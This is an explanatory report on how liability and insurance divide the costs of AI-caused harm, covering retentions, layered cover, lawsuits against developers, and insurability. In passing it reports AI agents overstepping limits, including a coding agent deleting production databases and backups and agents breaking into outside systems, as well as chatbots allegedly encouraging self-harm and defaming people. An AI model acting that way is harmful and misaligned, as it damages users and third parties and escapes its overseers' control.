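# Insuring harms caused by AI, and how much of the loss developers can bear themselves

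## What does it mean for a developer to bear the first loss?

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes harm, the company that developed it, the company's insurer, the state, or the victims may bear the cost. Liability law determines whether the victims can make the developer pay, while insurance contracts and the developer's own finances determine where the money comes from and whether there is enough. How the cost is divided affects prevention as well as compensation, because a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to avoid causing it.

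Losses caused by AI range from routine to ruinous. In April 2026 a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software, deleted the production databases of the company PocketOS and their backups in nine seconds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). Insurers who specialise in AI risk put the potential legal liabilities of the biggest AI companies in the tens of billions of dollars, if not the hundreds, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report of October 2026. Those insurers sell coverage that a high estimate makes more attractive. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, doesn't sell insurance, but it warned prospective investors in its registration statement that no single insurer, and potentially not even the whole industry, may have the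 capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

Suppose, then, that a court orders a developer to pay $500 million to the people its system has harmed. Who pays?

### How a developer and its insurers divide a loss

Under a liability policy, an insurer promises to pay damages that its customer owes to other people. The victims may also have their own insurance, such as health cover. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, points out that liability insurers routinely pay for injuries that the victims' own policies already cover, so when the law leaves a loss with the victims, their insurers may be the ones who pay for it.

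The customer pays a *premium*, usually every year, and the insurer covers losses up to a *limit*. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives typical premiums of 0.3% to 3% of the limit for technology errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers mistakes in a technology company's products and services. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up.) At those rates, a $10 million limit would cost between $30,000 and $300,000 a year. Some policies also contain sublimits, which are lower limits for particular kinds of claim. According to Infosecurity Magazine, a company with $5 million of cyber cover might have only $500,000 of it available for an AI claim.

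The *retention* is the amount of each loss that the customer bears. It is normally the *first loss*, the part that the customer must bear before anyone else pays.

Few insurers will risk hundreds of millions of dollars on one customer, so large companies buy cover in *layers*. Each layer covers the part of a loss between two amounts, and the lower amount is called its attachment point. A different insurer or group of insurers may carry each layer. Insurers spread the risk further through reinsurance, in which a reinsurer agrees to pay part of the claims in return for part of the premium. Reinsurance lets an insurer offer higher limits than it could support alone, but it doesn't change the developer's share of the loss.

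Suppose a developer keeps the first $50 million of any loss and buys $300 million of cover above that. One insurer carries the layer from $50 million to $150 million, and another the layer from $150 million to $350 million. On a loss of size *L*, a layer with attachment point *a* and limit *c* pays nothing if *L* is below *a*; otherwise it pays *L* − *a* or *c*, whichever is smaller. The table applies this rule to four judgments, in millions of dollars.

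| Judgment | First loss (developer) | Lower layer (insurer) | Upper layer (insurer) | Remainder above all cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 120 | 50 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| 500 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 150 |
| 2,000 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 1,650 |

The developer owes the first $50 million and the last $150 million of the $500 million, or $200 million in total. It knows the size of the first loss in advance, can set money aside for it, and will pay at least some of it whenever anything goes wrong. The last portion has no upper limit and arises only after the largest losses, and the developer may be unable to pay it. If the company had $120 million left after paying the first $50 million, the victims would receive $30 million less than they were owed.

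A company is *judgment-proof* if it has too few assets to pay the damages a court could award. A large enough loss can put any company in this position, not only a shell company. A proposal for shared liability among AI companies, published on the University of Oxford law faculty's blog (2025), starts from the observation that no single AI company could pay in full for a sufficiently catastrophic event, so each company's liability is limited in practice to what it can pay.

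Insurance covers the part of a loss between $50 million and $350 million. The developer pays nothing towards that part at the time, though its premium may rise later. Economists use the term *moral hazard* for the weaker motive to prevent a loss when someone else will pay for it.

The table assumes one judgment from one event. Insurers apply retentions and limits to each claim, so the way a contract counts claims can shift large sums between the developer and its insurers. In Trout's example, a technology company has a limit of $5 million per claim, and a single data breach leads to 50 lawsuits. The insurer owes at most $5 million in total, because all the suits stem from one error. A separate aggregate limit caps what the insurer pays over the whole policy period. With retentions, grouping suits into one claim helps the developer. If 50 suits over one faulty model count as one claim, the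 developer pays only one retention of $50 million. If ten unrelated failures cost $40 million each, every loss falls within the retention. Unless the contract also caps the total the developer must retain in a year, it pays the full $400 million, twice its share of the $500 million judgment.

### Who writes the first cheque

A retention can be a *deductible* or a *self-insured retention*. IRMI's *self-insured retention (SIR)*, an entry in an insurance reference work, illustrates the difference with a claim that costs $100,000 in damages and defence. Under a policy with a $25,000 deductible, the insurer pays the full $100,000 and then bills its customer for $25,000. Under a policy with a $25,000 self-insured retention, the customer pays the first $25,000 and the insurer pays the other $75,000. The customer ends up paying $25,000 either way. Business Law Today's *Treatment of Deductibles and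 Self-Insured Retentions in Bankruptcy* notes that courts often use the two terms interchangeably, which is harmless as long as the customer is solvent.

If a developer becomes insolvent, its victims are safer with a deductible than with a self-insured retention. Under a deductible policy, the insurer owes the victim from the first dollar and bears the risk that the developer will never repay it, so it often holds collateral. Only the developer has promised to pay a self-insured retention. If an insolvent developer cannot pay it, the insurer may also dispute what it owes above that amount. BARBRI's *Self-Insured Retentions and Deductibles*, a notice for a lawyers' course, mentions litigation over this issue.

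The two forms also differ in how much cover they provide. A deductible typically reduces the amount the insurer will pay under the policy limit. In an example from Insurance Journal's *Large Deductible Versus Self-Insured Retention* (2021), a $1 million policy with a $250,000 deductible provides $750,000 of protection. If our developer had agreed to a $50 million deductible within a $300 million limit, its insurers would have paid only $250 million of the $500 million judgment, and its own share would have risen from $200 million to $250 million.

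With a self-insured retention, the developer runs its own defence and chooses its own lawyers. If defence costs count towards the retention, as in IRMI's example, $20 million of legal fees would leave only $30 million of the developer's $50 million for the victims. The insurer above the retention generally has no role in losses that stay below its attachment point, according to IRMI's *self insured retentions versus deductibles*, although it may demand notice of a claim that comes close. An insurer whose cover starts at $50 million may therefore learn little about a developer's smaller failures.

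### Claims that arrive years later

So far the harm, the claim and the payment have all happened at once, but some risks are *long-tailed*, meaning that claims may arrive many years after the act that caused them. Asbestos is the standard example. Workers breathed in the fibres in the 1950s and 1960s, and the costly lawsuits followed decades later. Insurers have two ways of deciding which year's policy applies to such claims.

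An *occurrence* policy covers incidents that happen during the policy year, no matter when the claim is made. A *claims-made* policy covers claims made during the policy year, even if the mistake is older. If a developer releases a flawed model in 2027, the flaw injures people in 2028, and they sue in 2031, the 2028 insurer pays under an occurrence policy. Under a claims-made policy, the 2031 insurer pays, provided the developer still has a policy and it reaches back far enough. Many claims-made policies have a retroactive date and don't cover errors made before it.

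Insurers have good reason to prefer the claims-made form for harms that emerge slowly, because an occurrence policy can leave them liable for decades. ProAssurance's *the difference occurrence vs. claims made*, written by an insurer of doctors, says the claims-made form removes part of the uncertainty that long-tailed claims create and has lower prices in the early years. The customer takes on some of that uncertainty. If a company changes insurer, switches to an occurrence policy or goes out of business, a claim can arrive when no policy covers it. The company can close this gap by buying an extended reporting period. PropertyCasualty360's *Claims-made vs. Occurrence coverages* (2023) says these extensions are usually sold in one-year increments, up to five years and sometimes longer, for a multiple of the old premium that grows with the length of the extension.

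David Halbreich, a lawyer who represents policyholders, says in Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* that the policies covering AI companies' directors and professional errors are typically claims-made. If a customer discovers that a model's outputs have been getting worse for eighteen months, he says, the current policy can cover the claim unless the original error predates the policy's retroactive date. But if another customer complained about the same fault in an earlier year, the insurer may treat both complaints as a single claim from that year, which would put the new one outside the current policy. A claim over conduct both before and after a merger may also fall outside both the acquired company's extended cover and the buyer's new policy.

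Delayed claims also make it less certain that the developer will bear the first loss. Trout observes that deductibles are moot if the original policyholder no longer exists when the claim arrives. If a developer owes the first $50 million of a claim in 2031, it can pay only what it has at that time.

### Three arrangements that share a name

People use "retained liability" and "self-insurance" for arrangements with very different effects. A company may carry a small deductible under a large policy. It may cover losses up to its whole net worth, with a policy that pays only above that level. Or it may have no insurance and pay all judgments, settlements and defence costs itself, which the law firm Johnson & Bell calls true self-insurance.

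The following table compares them for a developer with a net worth of $2 billion. Where the developer has insurance, it has $1 billion of cover above its retention. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Arrangement | Judgment | Developer pays | Insurers pay | Victims go without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million deductible | 500 | 1 | 499 | 0 |
| Net worth first, cover above it | 500 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
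| No insurance | 500 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| $1 million deductible | 5,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Net worth first, cover above it | 5,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| No insurance | 5,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 3,000 |

Premiums aside, a developer that puts up its whole net worth beneath a policy pays the same as an uninsured developer for a judgment of any size. The policy benefits only the victims, and only in the extreme case. Starting the same $1 billion of cover above a small deductible instead does nothing more for the victims in either row, but it cuts the developer's bill for the smaller judgment from $500 million to $1 million. The net-worth arrangement also has a practical weakness that the table doesn't show. The insurer's duty begins when its customer runs out of money, which is when disputes over unpaid retentions arise.

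A developer with an insurance policy may still bear the loss if its insurer is a *captive*, an insurance company owned by the firm it insures. A *pure captive* insures only its parent. The parent holds a policy with a premium and a limit, but the loss stays within the corporate group unless the captive has bought reinsurance. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, expects the major AI companies to turn to pure captives if insurers exclude catastrophic AI risks, and notes that Google and Microsoft already use them.

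Companies mix these arrangements. OpenAI had secured about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks by October 2025 and was considering drawing on roughly $60 billion of investors' money to meet larger claims, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*.

### How large is a meaningful retention?

The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz regard a deductible as simply the absence of insurance for that part of the loss. Trout grants that they have a point but replies that even small deductibles can have a disproportionate effect on behaviour. The amount matters on either view, but Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, does not name a figure, calling only for compulsory insurance with enough cost-sharing to keep developers exposed to losses.

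No single retention would suit every developer. A retention is meaningful if it is large enough to change the developer's decisions and small enough that the developer can pay it when a claim comes. Fifty million dollars is less than a tenth of one percent of the $60 billion that OpenAI had available. A retention of that size might influence the manager of one product, but it seems unlikely to delay the release of a major model.

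The most a developer can usefully retain depends on what it could pay, which may be far less than its market value because the disaster that produces the claim can also crash its share price. Weil puts the limit at the company's liquidation value and holds that judgments above it add no deterrence. A retention above that limit gives the developer no further reason to take care and can leave victims worse off. If a start-up with $20 million in assets agreed to bear the first $50 million of a loss, it would be unable to pay the last $30 million of its share, and its insurers would not have agreed to cover it.

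## For which harms can a developer be made to pay?

A developer has to bear or insure a loss only if the law makes it pay. American claimants can seek money from a developer on five main grounds: copyright, negligence, product liability, strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, and defamation. The table shows where the best-known claims stood at the start of December 2026.

| Claim | Route | Amount | Status |
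|---|---|---|---|
| Authors against Anthropic | Copyright | $1.5 billion | Settled; first payments in November 2026 |
| Families and users against OpenAI | Negligence, product liability | Not fixed | Pending |
| Garcia against Character Technologies | Product liability | Not public | Settled before a ruling on the merits |
| Crash victims against Tesla | Product liability | Over $240 million | Jury verdict in 2025 |
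| Wolf River Electric against Google | Defamation | $110 million to $210 million claimed | Pending in state court |
| Robby Starbuck against Google | Defamation | $15 million claimed | Pending; survived a motion to dismiss |
| Organisations whose systems AI agents entered | Probably negligence | Unknown | No known payment |

### Copyright

A copyright claimant must own the work and show that the defendant copied it without permission. The defendant can argue that the copying was *fair use*, an exception in American law that judges apply case by case. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude was fair use but that Anthropic's "central library" of more than seven million pirated books was not, according to The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit*. Anthropic settled before a trial on damages.

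Anthropic had good reason to settle, at about $3,000 a book. American law lets the owner of a registered work claim at least $750 per work, and up to $150,000 if the copying was wilful, without proving any financial loss. The settlement covers more than 482,000 books, according to the Associated Press' *Judge Approves a $1.5B Anthropic Settlement Over Books Used to Train Claude* (2026). For that many books, the legal minimum is about $360 million and the maximum about $72 billion. The Indian Express puts the potential damages at trial higher, in the hundreds of billions.

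The court gave final approval to the Anthropic copyright settlement on 20 July 2026, and the settlement website announced a first instalment of about 70% of each award for the week of 23 November. The novelist Courtney Milan reported receiving hers, according to Infobae's *Anthropic inicia el pago de USD 1.500 millones a escritores tras demanda* (2026). The rest should follow early in 2027, once Anthropic has finished paying into the fund. Some authors and publishers left the settlement and are still suing. The settlement does not permit Anthropic to use copyrighted books in future training.

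These authors did not have to show that Claude did anything harmful. Anthropic itself had downloaded the files, and the law set damages for each one. Claimants who say that a model's behaviour injured them have neither advantage. The largest payment so far therefore gives developers a strong reason to buy the books they use, but little reason to make their models safer.

### Negligence

*Negligence* is liability that arises only if the defendant failed to take reasonable care. The claimant must prove that the developer owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm.

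The developer's duty is in dispute whenever a user, rather than the model, injures someone. The widow of a man killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University has sued OpenAI over the accused gunman's conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

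Breach is hard to prove. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares the developer to a driver who runs someone over with an SUV. A court will ask whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether anyone needed such a large car. Similarly, Weil expects courts to ask whether a developer ran the usual tests and installed the usual safeguards, but not whether it should have released a powerful and poorly understood model. A developer that did what its competitors do would probably win, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards could fail.

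A claimant must also show that the product caused the harm. The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, say that ChatGPT encouraged him. OpenAI answered that his own misuse of the product caused or contributed to the harm, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. A jury would have to decide what a troubled teenager would have done without the chatbot. Chat logs can't show that, though they help the family because they are a fuller record than most defendants leave of their dealings with a victim.

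One event can also raise more than one question of causation. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions. The two estates filed separate suits against OpenAI. OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss the suit brought by Soelberg's estate, and in April 2026 he refused. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports his reasoning that whether the model caused a murder is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused a suicide. OpenAI must therefore defend two suits over the same event, and the wording of its insurance policies will determine whether it pays one retention or two.

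Some plaintiffs try to make breach easier to prove by arguing that the developer broke a criminal law. Under a doctrine called negligence *per se*, a court may treat the violation of a statute as carelessness if the statute was meant to prevent the harm in question. Four of the eight cases in a November 2025 motion to coordinate the ChatGPT suits rely on this doctrine, citing California's ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Deliberateness may be hard to prove, because somebody at OpenAI would presumably have had to intend the result.

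The agent intrusions of 2026 look like easier cases. In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). Between July and September Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Anthropic's tests involved no customer or criminal who could share the blame, and courts recognise mistakes like a misconfigured test as carelessness.

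Such victims may not have lost enough to justify suing. Australia's prime minister described the direct effects of the Medicare breach as minor. American negligence law also gives little help to claimants who have lost money but suffered no injury or property damage, and courts disagree about whether data counts as property. The incidents may alarm regulators but cost the developers relatively little in damages.

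### Product liability

A product liability claimant must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but need not prove that the maker was careless. A product can be defective because one item was made incorrectly, because the design was unsafe, or because the warnings were inadequate. Claims about chatbots concern design and warnings. For a design defect, many American courts expect the claimant to identify a safer design that the maker could have used.

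Lawyers for the family of Bowen Wan, an Amazon engineer with epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT gave her a 25-day plan for stopping her seizure medication and that she died two days after her last dose. Under OpenAI's published rules for its models, users cannot override the refusal to reproduce copyrighted text, but the guidance against regulated medical advice carries less authority. The lawyers conclude from this difference that OpenAI knew how to build the safeguard she needed, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. OpenAI replied that it has since discontinued the model.

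Product liability does not extend to services, so these claims can succeed only if a court accepts that a chatbot is a product. OpenAI's filings describe ChatGPT as a "software based service", and if the court agrees, the product liability claims fail, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). The nearest precedent is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal case in Florida about the Character AI chatbot. National Law Review reports that the judge found the chatbot to be a product for the purposes of the claims, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence's point of view, says the question remained open. The two accounts disagree less than they seem to, because the judge was deciding only whether the claims could go ahead, and the parties settled before anyone had to prove them.

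Developers have two further defences. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields online services from liability for content that other people supply, and the First Amendment protects speech. Section 230 fits chatbots badly because they compose their own answers. Plaintiffs have also learned to challenge a product's design rather than its content. In a California trial over social media addiction, a jury accepted that approach and awarded a young user millions from Meta and YouTube. In June 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict under Section 230 or the First Amendment, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*. Meta expects to win on appeal, and developers and insurers can't be sure how far courts will accept the design argument until the higher courts rule.

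Even without these defences, ordinary limits on liability remain. In *De Leon v. DraftKings*, a case about online gambling, a federal court in New York dismissed addiction claims because the state's product liability law requires physical injury. The same rule would block many claims for psychological harm caused by chatbots, but not claims over a death.

OpenAI now faces these questions in twelve cases that the San Francisco Superior Court coordinated in February 2026, and in others filed since. According to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026), three were filed together in October, one over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib and two by people who say that ChatGPT drove them into psychosis.

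Only one large jury award has involved AI that injured someone. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) reports that in 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot software and awarded more than $240 million. Because a car is plainly a product and a crash plainly causes physical injury, the verdict is better evidence of how much juries will award than of whether chatbot cases will reach a jury.

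### Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities

*Strict liability* is a duty to pay for harm whether or not the defendant was careless. Product liability is strict but still requires a defect. For a few activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, the law doesn't require a defect, and the claimant has to prove only that the harm came from the danger that makes the activity abnormal. Weil wants courts to treat frontier AI development the same way. He argues that best practices may not be good enough, and that a developer liable only for falling short of them has no reason to delay a model that best practices can't make safe.

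To qualify, an activity must be uncommon and must carry large risks even when people take care. The second condition suits Weil's argument, but whether the first is met depends on what counts as the activity. Very few companies train frontier models, but OpenAI says that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health every week, and a judge could easily regard such widespread use as common. Weil is proposing a rule for courts to adopt, and developers don't yet have to budget for it.

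Even under this rule, developers would not pay for some harms, however large their retention, because nobody could sue them. Weil concedes that nobody could bring a tort suit over AI systems that interfered in an election. The victims of one company's rushed product also could not sue the rival whose published research had set off the rush.

### Defamation

A defamation claimant must show that the defendant communicated a false and damaging statement about the claimant to someone else. American law also requires fault. Private persons and companies generally must prove negligence. Public figures must prove *actual malice*, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A model generates text by statistical prediction, so a claimant has to look for that knowledge in the people who run it.

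Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, tried to give Google that knowledge by complaining. He told the company in December 2023 that its chatbot was making false statements about him, complained again in February 2024, and wrote to its legal department in July and August 2025. He is suing over statements the chatbot made from August to October 2025, including invented accusations of rape and a criminal record. In July, Judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss the Delaware case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. The decision is narrow because a plaintiff in Delaware has to show only that success is possible at this stage, and because Google had assumed for the sake of its motion that AI output can be defamatory.

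Proving that anyone saw the statements can also be difficult. Starbuck alleges that Google's AI generated a response saying it had shown falsehoods about him to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that this response is unreliable, since Starbuck's whole case is that its AI generates false information. He had other evidence, including two people who asked him about the accusations.

The reader must also believe the statement. In May 2025 a Georgia court rejected the radio host Mark Walters's claim against OpenAI because the journalist who received the false answer had not believed it, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*. Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor suing Google, can show that customers believed the false statement about it. Google's AI falsely told people who searched for the company that Minnesota's attorney general was suing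 it, and customers cancelled contracts and gave the supposed lawsuit as their reason. Because the company is not a public figure, it has to prove only negligence.

The difficulty with Wolf River's suit against Google is the size of the claim. The company has documented about $388,000 in cancelled contracts. It puts its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and its total damages at $110 million to $210 million, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) reports. Most of that total would have to be lost sales to customers who never called and lost future business, and a jury could accept all of the company's evidence and still award only a fraction of it. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota's courts because Google had missed the thirty-day deadline for moving it to federal court.

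Claimants in Germany have had more success establishing responsibility. After Google's AI summaries falsely linked two publishers to scams, a regional court held that the summaries were Google's own content, according to Semafor's *German court rules on Google AI liability*. Google argued that users could check the answers, but the court replied that summaries would be pointless if everyone had to check them. *Google found responsible for AI generated search results* reports that the court ordered Google to remove the statements or pay a fine.

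### What business customers agree to bear

Businesses that buy access to a model usually sign a contract that caps the developer's liability at the fees they paid over the previous twelve months. Suppose a retailer pays $200,000 a year for a coding agent, and the agent destroys records worth $6 million. The retailer can recover at most $200,000 from the developer and must bear the other $5.8 million itself, unless it has its own insurance. If the same flaw caused the same loss for 1,000 such customers, they would lose $6 billion in total, and the developer would owe at most $200 million, equal to one year's revenue from those customers.

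Copyright is the usual exception. Developers commonly promise to defend business customers sued for copyright infringement over a model's output, and to pay any resulting damages outside the cap. The promise usually has conditions, such as that the customer did not switch off the filters or set out to copy a particular work.

A liability cap binds only the parties to the contract. A patient injured by a hospital's AI tool never agreed to the cap and can sue the developer for the full amount. The contract may require the hospital to reimburse the developer for such claims, but that helps only if the hospital can pay. A developer's own retention and insurance therefore matter most when the injured person is not a party to the contract.

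### Where the law is moving

OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, Senate Bill 3444, that would have narrowed developers' liability. A developer that published detailed safety and transparency plans would have been liable for the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or for at least $1 billion in property damage, only if it had acted intentionally or recklessly. A careless developer could therefore have owed damages for an accident that seriously injured 99 people but not for one that injured 100. Anthropic opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card", according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*.

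A different bill, Senate Bill 315, became law. It requires independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices every year (Edinger, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July with both companies' endorsement (Zimmermann, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*, 2026). The law could still matter in court, because an audit that criticised a safeguard would help a later claimant prove that the developer had been careless.

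Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, oppose new rules and argue that existing liability law would work better, according to Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. On 9 October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, the administration's new AI task force told developers to report incidents immediately and remedy any harm, or face unspecified consequences. Legal experts told Eastland that existing law may not be strong enough for this, and that few precedents settle whether the developer or the user should pay. For now, relying on existing law means waiting for the courts to decide the questions that OpenAI and Google are contesting.

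*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes one of several proposals in Congress, a bill being drafted by Senate negotiators led by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. It would give developers of the most advanced models a duty to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and federal law would override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published any text when Stan reported the terms in mid-September. Its effect on developers' liability will depend on whether victims can sue for a breach of the duty, and whether the bill also overrides the state negligence and product liability law on which nearly all the present suits depend.

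On 30 September, a bipartisan group of senators pressed for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models (Grande, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, 2026). A week later, a House Democrat proposed a draft that would make it easier for injured people to sue developers (Grande, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, 2026).

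European Union member states must apply the revised Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) from 9 December 2026. The directive counts software, including AI, as a product, so the argument that OpenAI is making in San Francisco would fail under it. The victim must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but does not have to prove carelessness. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the developer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume the defect or the causal link once the victim has shown that it is likely. A developer whose model is a component of another company's product can be liable alongside that company. A contract cannot take away the victim's rights.

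The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, but it excludes property used only for work and data used even partly for work. It would not compensate a contractor who was defamed or a business whose database was erased. It also applies only to products that reach the market after 9 December, so the models behind today's lawsuits remain under the old rules. Claims normally expire ten years after the product's release, or twenty-five if an injury is slow to appear, so developers and their insurers face a long-tail risk.

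Developers can still escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless a member state has removed this defence. The defence rarely helps carmakers much, but it may be more useful to companies whose AI models regularly surprise the people who built them.

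## What makes AI losses hard to price?

To price a policy, an insurer estimates how often it will have to pay and how much, then adds its running costs and a return for the investors whose money covers a bad year. A motor insurer can draw on millions of past accidents, but an insurer that covers a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) has only a few settlements and many unfinished lawsuits. For the largest losses, the price depends more on whether many claims could share a cause, and on how much money the insurer must hold to pay them, than on the missing data that insurers usually blame for high prices and refusals.

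### Berliner's nine criteria

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out nine criteria for judging whether private insurers can cover a risk. Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) applied them to generative AI in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, written for the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's international think tank. The last column marks the criteria they judged generative AI to violate under traditional insurance models.

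| Criterion | What an insurer needs | Difficulty with generative AI | Violated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses that occur by chance, at a rate it can identify | Without systematic testing, nobody can tell whether failures are random | No |
| Maximum possible loss | A worst case it can afford | Faulty code could disrupt services on a massive scale | Yes |
| Average loss | A moderate cost per incident | Misinformation and regulatory fines can be very costly | Yes |
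| Loss frequency | Enough losses to estimate a rate | There is little history, though losses should become frequent enough in time | No |
| Information asymmetry | Customers who don't know far more about the risk than it does | Insurers struggle to verify safeguards | Yes |
| Adequate premiums | Prices that cover its costs and that customers can afford | Uncertainty raises prices, which hurts small firms most | No |
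| Acceptable limits | Limits that suit both sides | Insurers hesitate to offer high ones | No |
| Public policy | Cover that society accepts | Harmful or biased content raises ethical objections | No |
| Legal permissibility | Law that permits the cover and defines the risk | Copyright, liability and AI law are all changing | No |

Generative AI may only partly meet a criterion marked "no" in the table. It is under strain on five of those six criteria, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. Jia and colleagues call their ratings subjective. They were also judging generative AI in businesses of every kind, few of which could cause as much damage as a frontier developer.

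An insurer can cap its loss on any one policy by setting a limit, but the maximum possible loss still becomes unmanageable when many policies pay out at once, or when a customer needs a higher limit than anyone will sell.

In discussing average losses, CSIS groups four cases as one kind of failure, in which a system confidently generates false content. A mistake by Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline 812 Canadian dollars, the engineering firm Arup lost $25 million to a deepfake of its executives, Google faces a $110 million defamation claim, and Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. A sensible insurer would not put these in one category, because criminals made the Arup deepfake and Anthropic paid for downloading pirated books, not for false answers. The Air Canada and Google cases both concern false answers, but the amount claimed from Google, which no court has awarded,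 is more than 100,000 times Air Canada's loss.

Information asymmetry causes moral hazard and *adverse selection*, the tendency of the riskiest customers to buy the most insurance. Suppose half of an insurer's customers have a 1% yearly chance of a $10 million claim and the other half have a 3% chance. Their expected yearly costs are $100,000 and $300,000 per customer. An insurer that can't tell them apart must charge everyone $200,000. Some of the safer customers decide this is too much and leave, which raises the average cost of those who remain, so the insurer raises its price. It may eventually charge $300,000 and sell only to the riskier half.

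Insurers know little about their customers' AI. A mid-2025 Lloyd's Market Association survey of 144 market participants found that underwriters collect little data on how customers use it, CSIS reports. In a Geneva Association survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers, firms that had suffered severe AI failures were more interested in cover. This could be adverse selection, or those firms may have learnt what a failure costs. A frontier developer should be easier to investigate than thousands of small businesses, because one large policy justifies more effort. Industry insiders told Trout that policies with limits above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention. But most people who understand frontier models work for the developers.

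Some AI harms pass Berliner's test. Privcore, a privacy consultancy, sorts the harms by the number, size and correlation of claims, and warns that claims that are numerous, large and highly correlated may be uninsurable.

### How a shared cause defeats pooling

An insurer can't predict whether one policyholder will make a claim, but it can predict the total for thousands of policyholders quite well, provided that their losses are independent. The *standard deviation* measures how far a total typically strays from its average, and the *variance* is its square. Let σ² be the variance of each policy's losses, and let ρ be the correlation between any two policies, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always suffer losses together. The variance of the total for *n* policies is

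*n*σ²[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ].

If the policies were independent, the variance of their total losses would be only *n*σ². Correlation adds ρσ² for each pairing of one of the *n* policies with one of the *n* − 1 others. The number of pairings grows with the square of *n*, so in a large pool even a tiny correlation adds more variance than the *n*σ² term does.

An insurer that sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a year, expects 100 claims, or $100 million. The variance of each policy's claim count, σ², is 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.0099. If the policies are independent, the variance of the total is 99 and the standard deviation is about 10 claims. If ρ is 0.01, the expression in brackets is about 101, so the variance rises to about 10,000 and the standard deviation to about 100 claims, as much as the expected total. The next table repeats the calculation for a smaller and a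 larger pool.

| Policies | Expected claims | Standard deviation if independent | Standard deviation if ρ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 9,950 |

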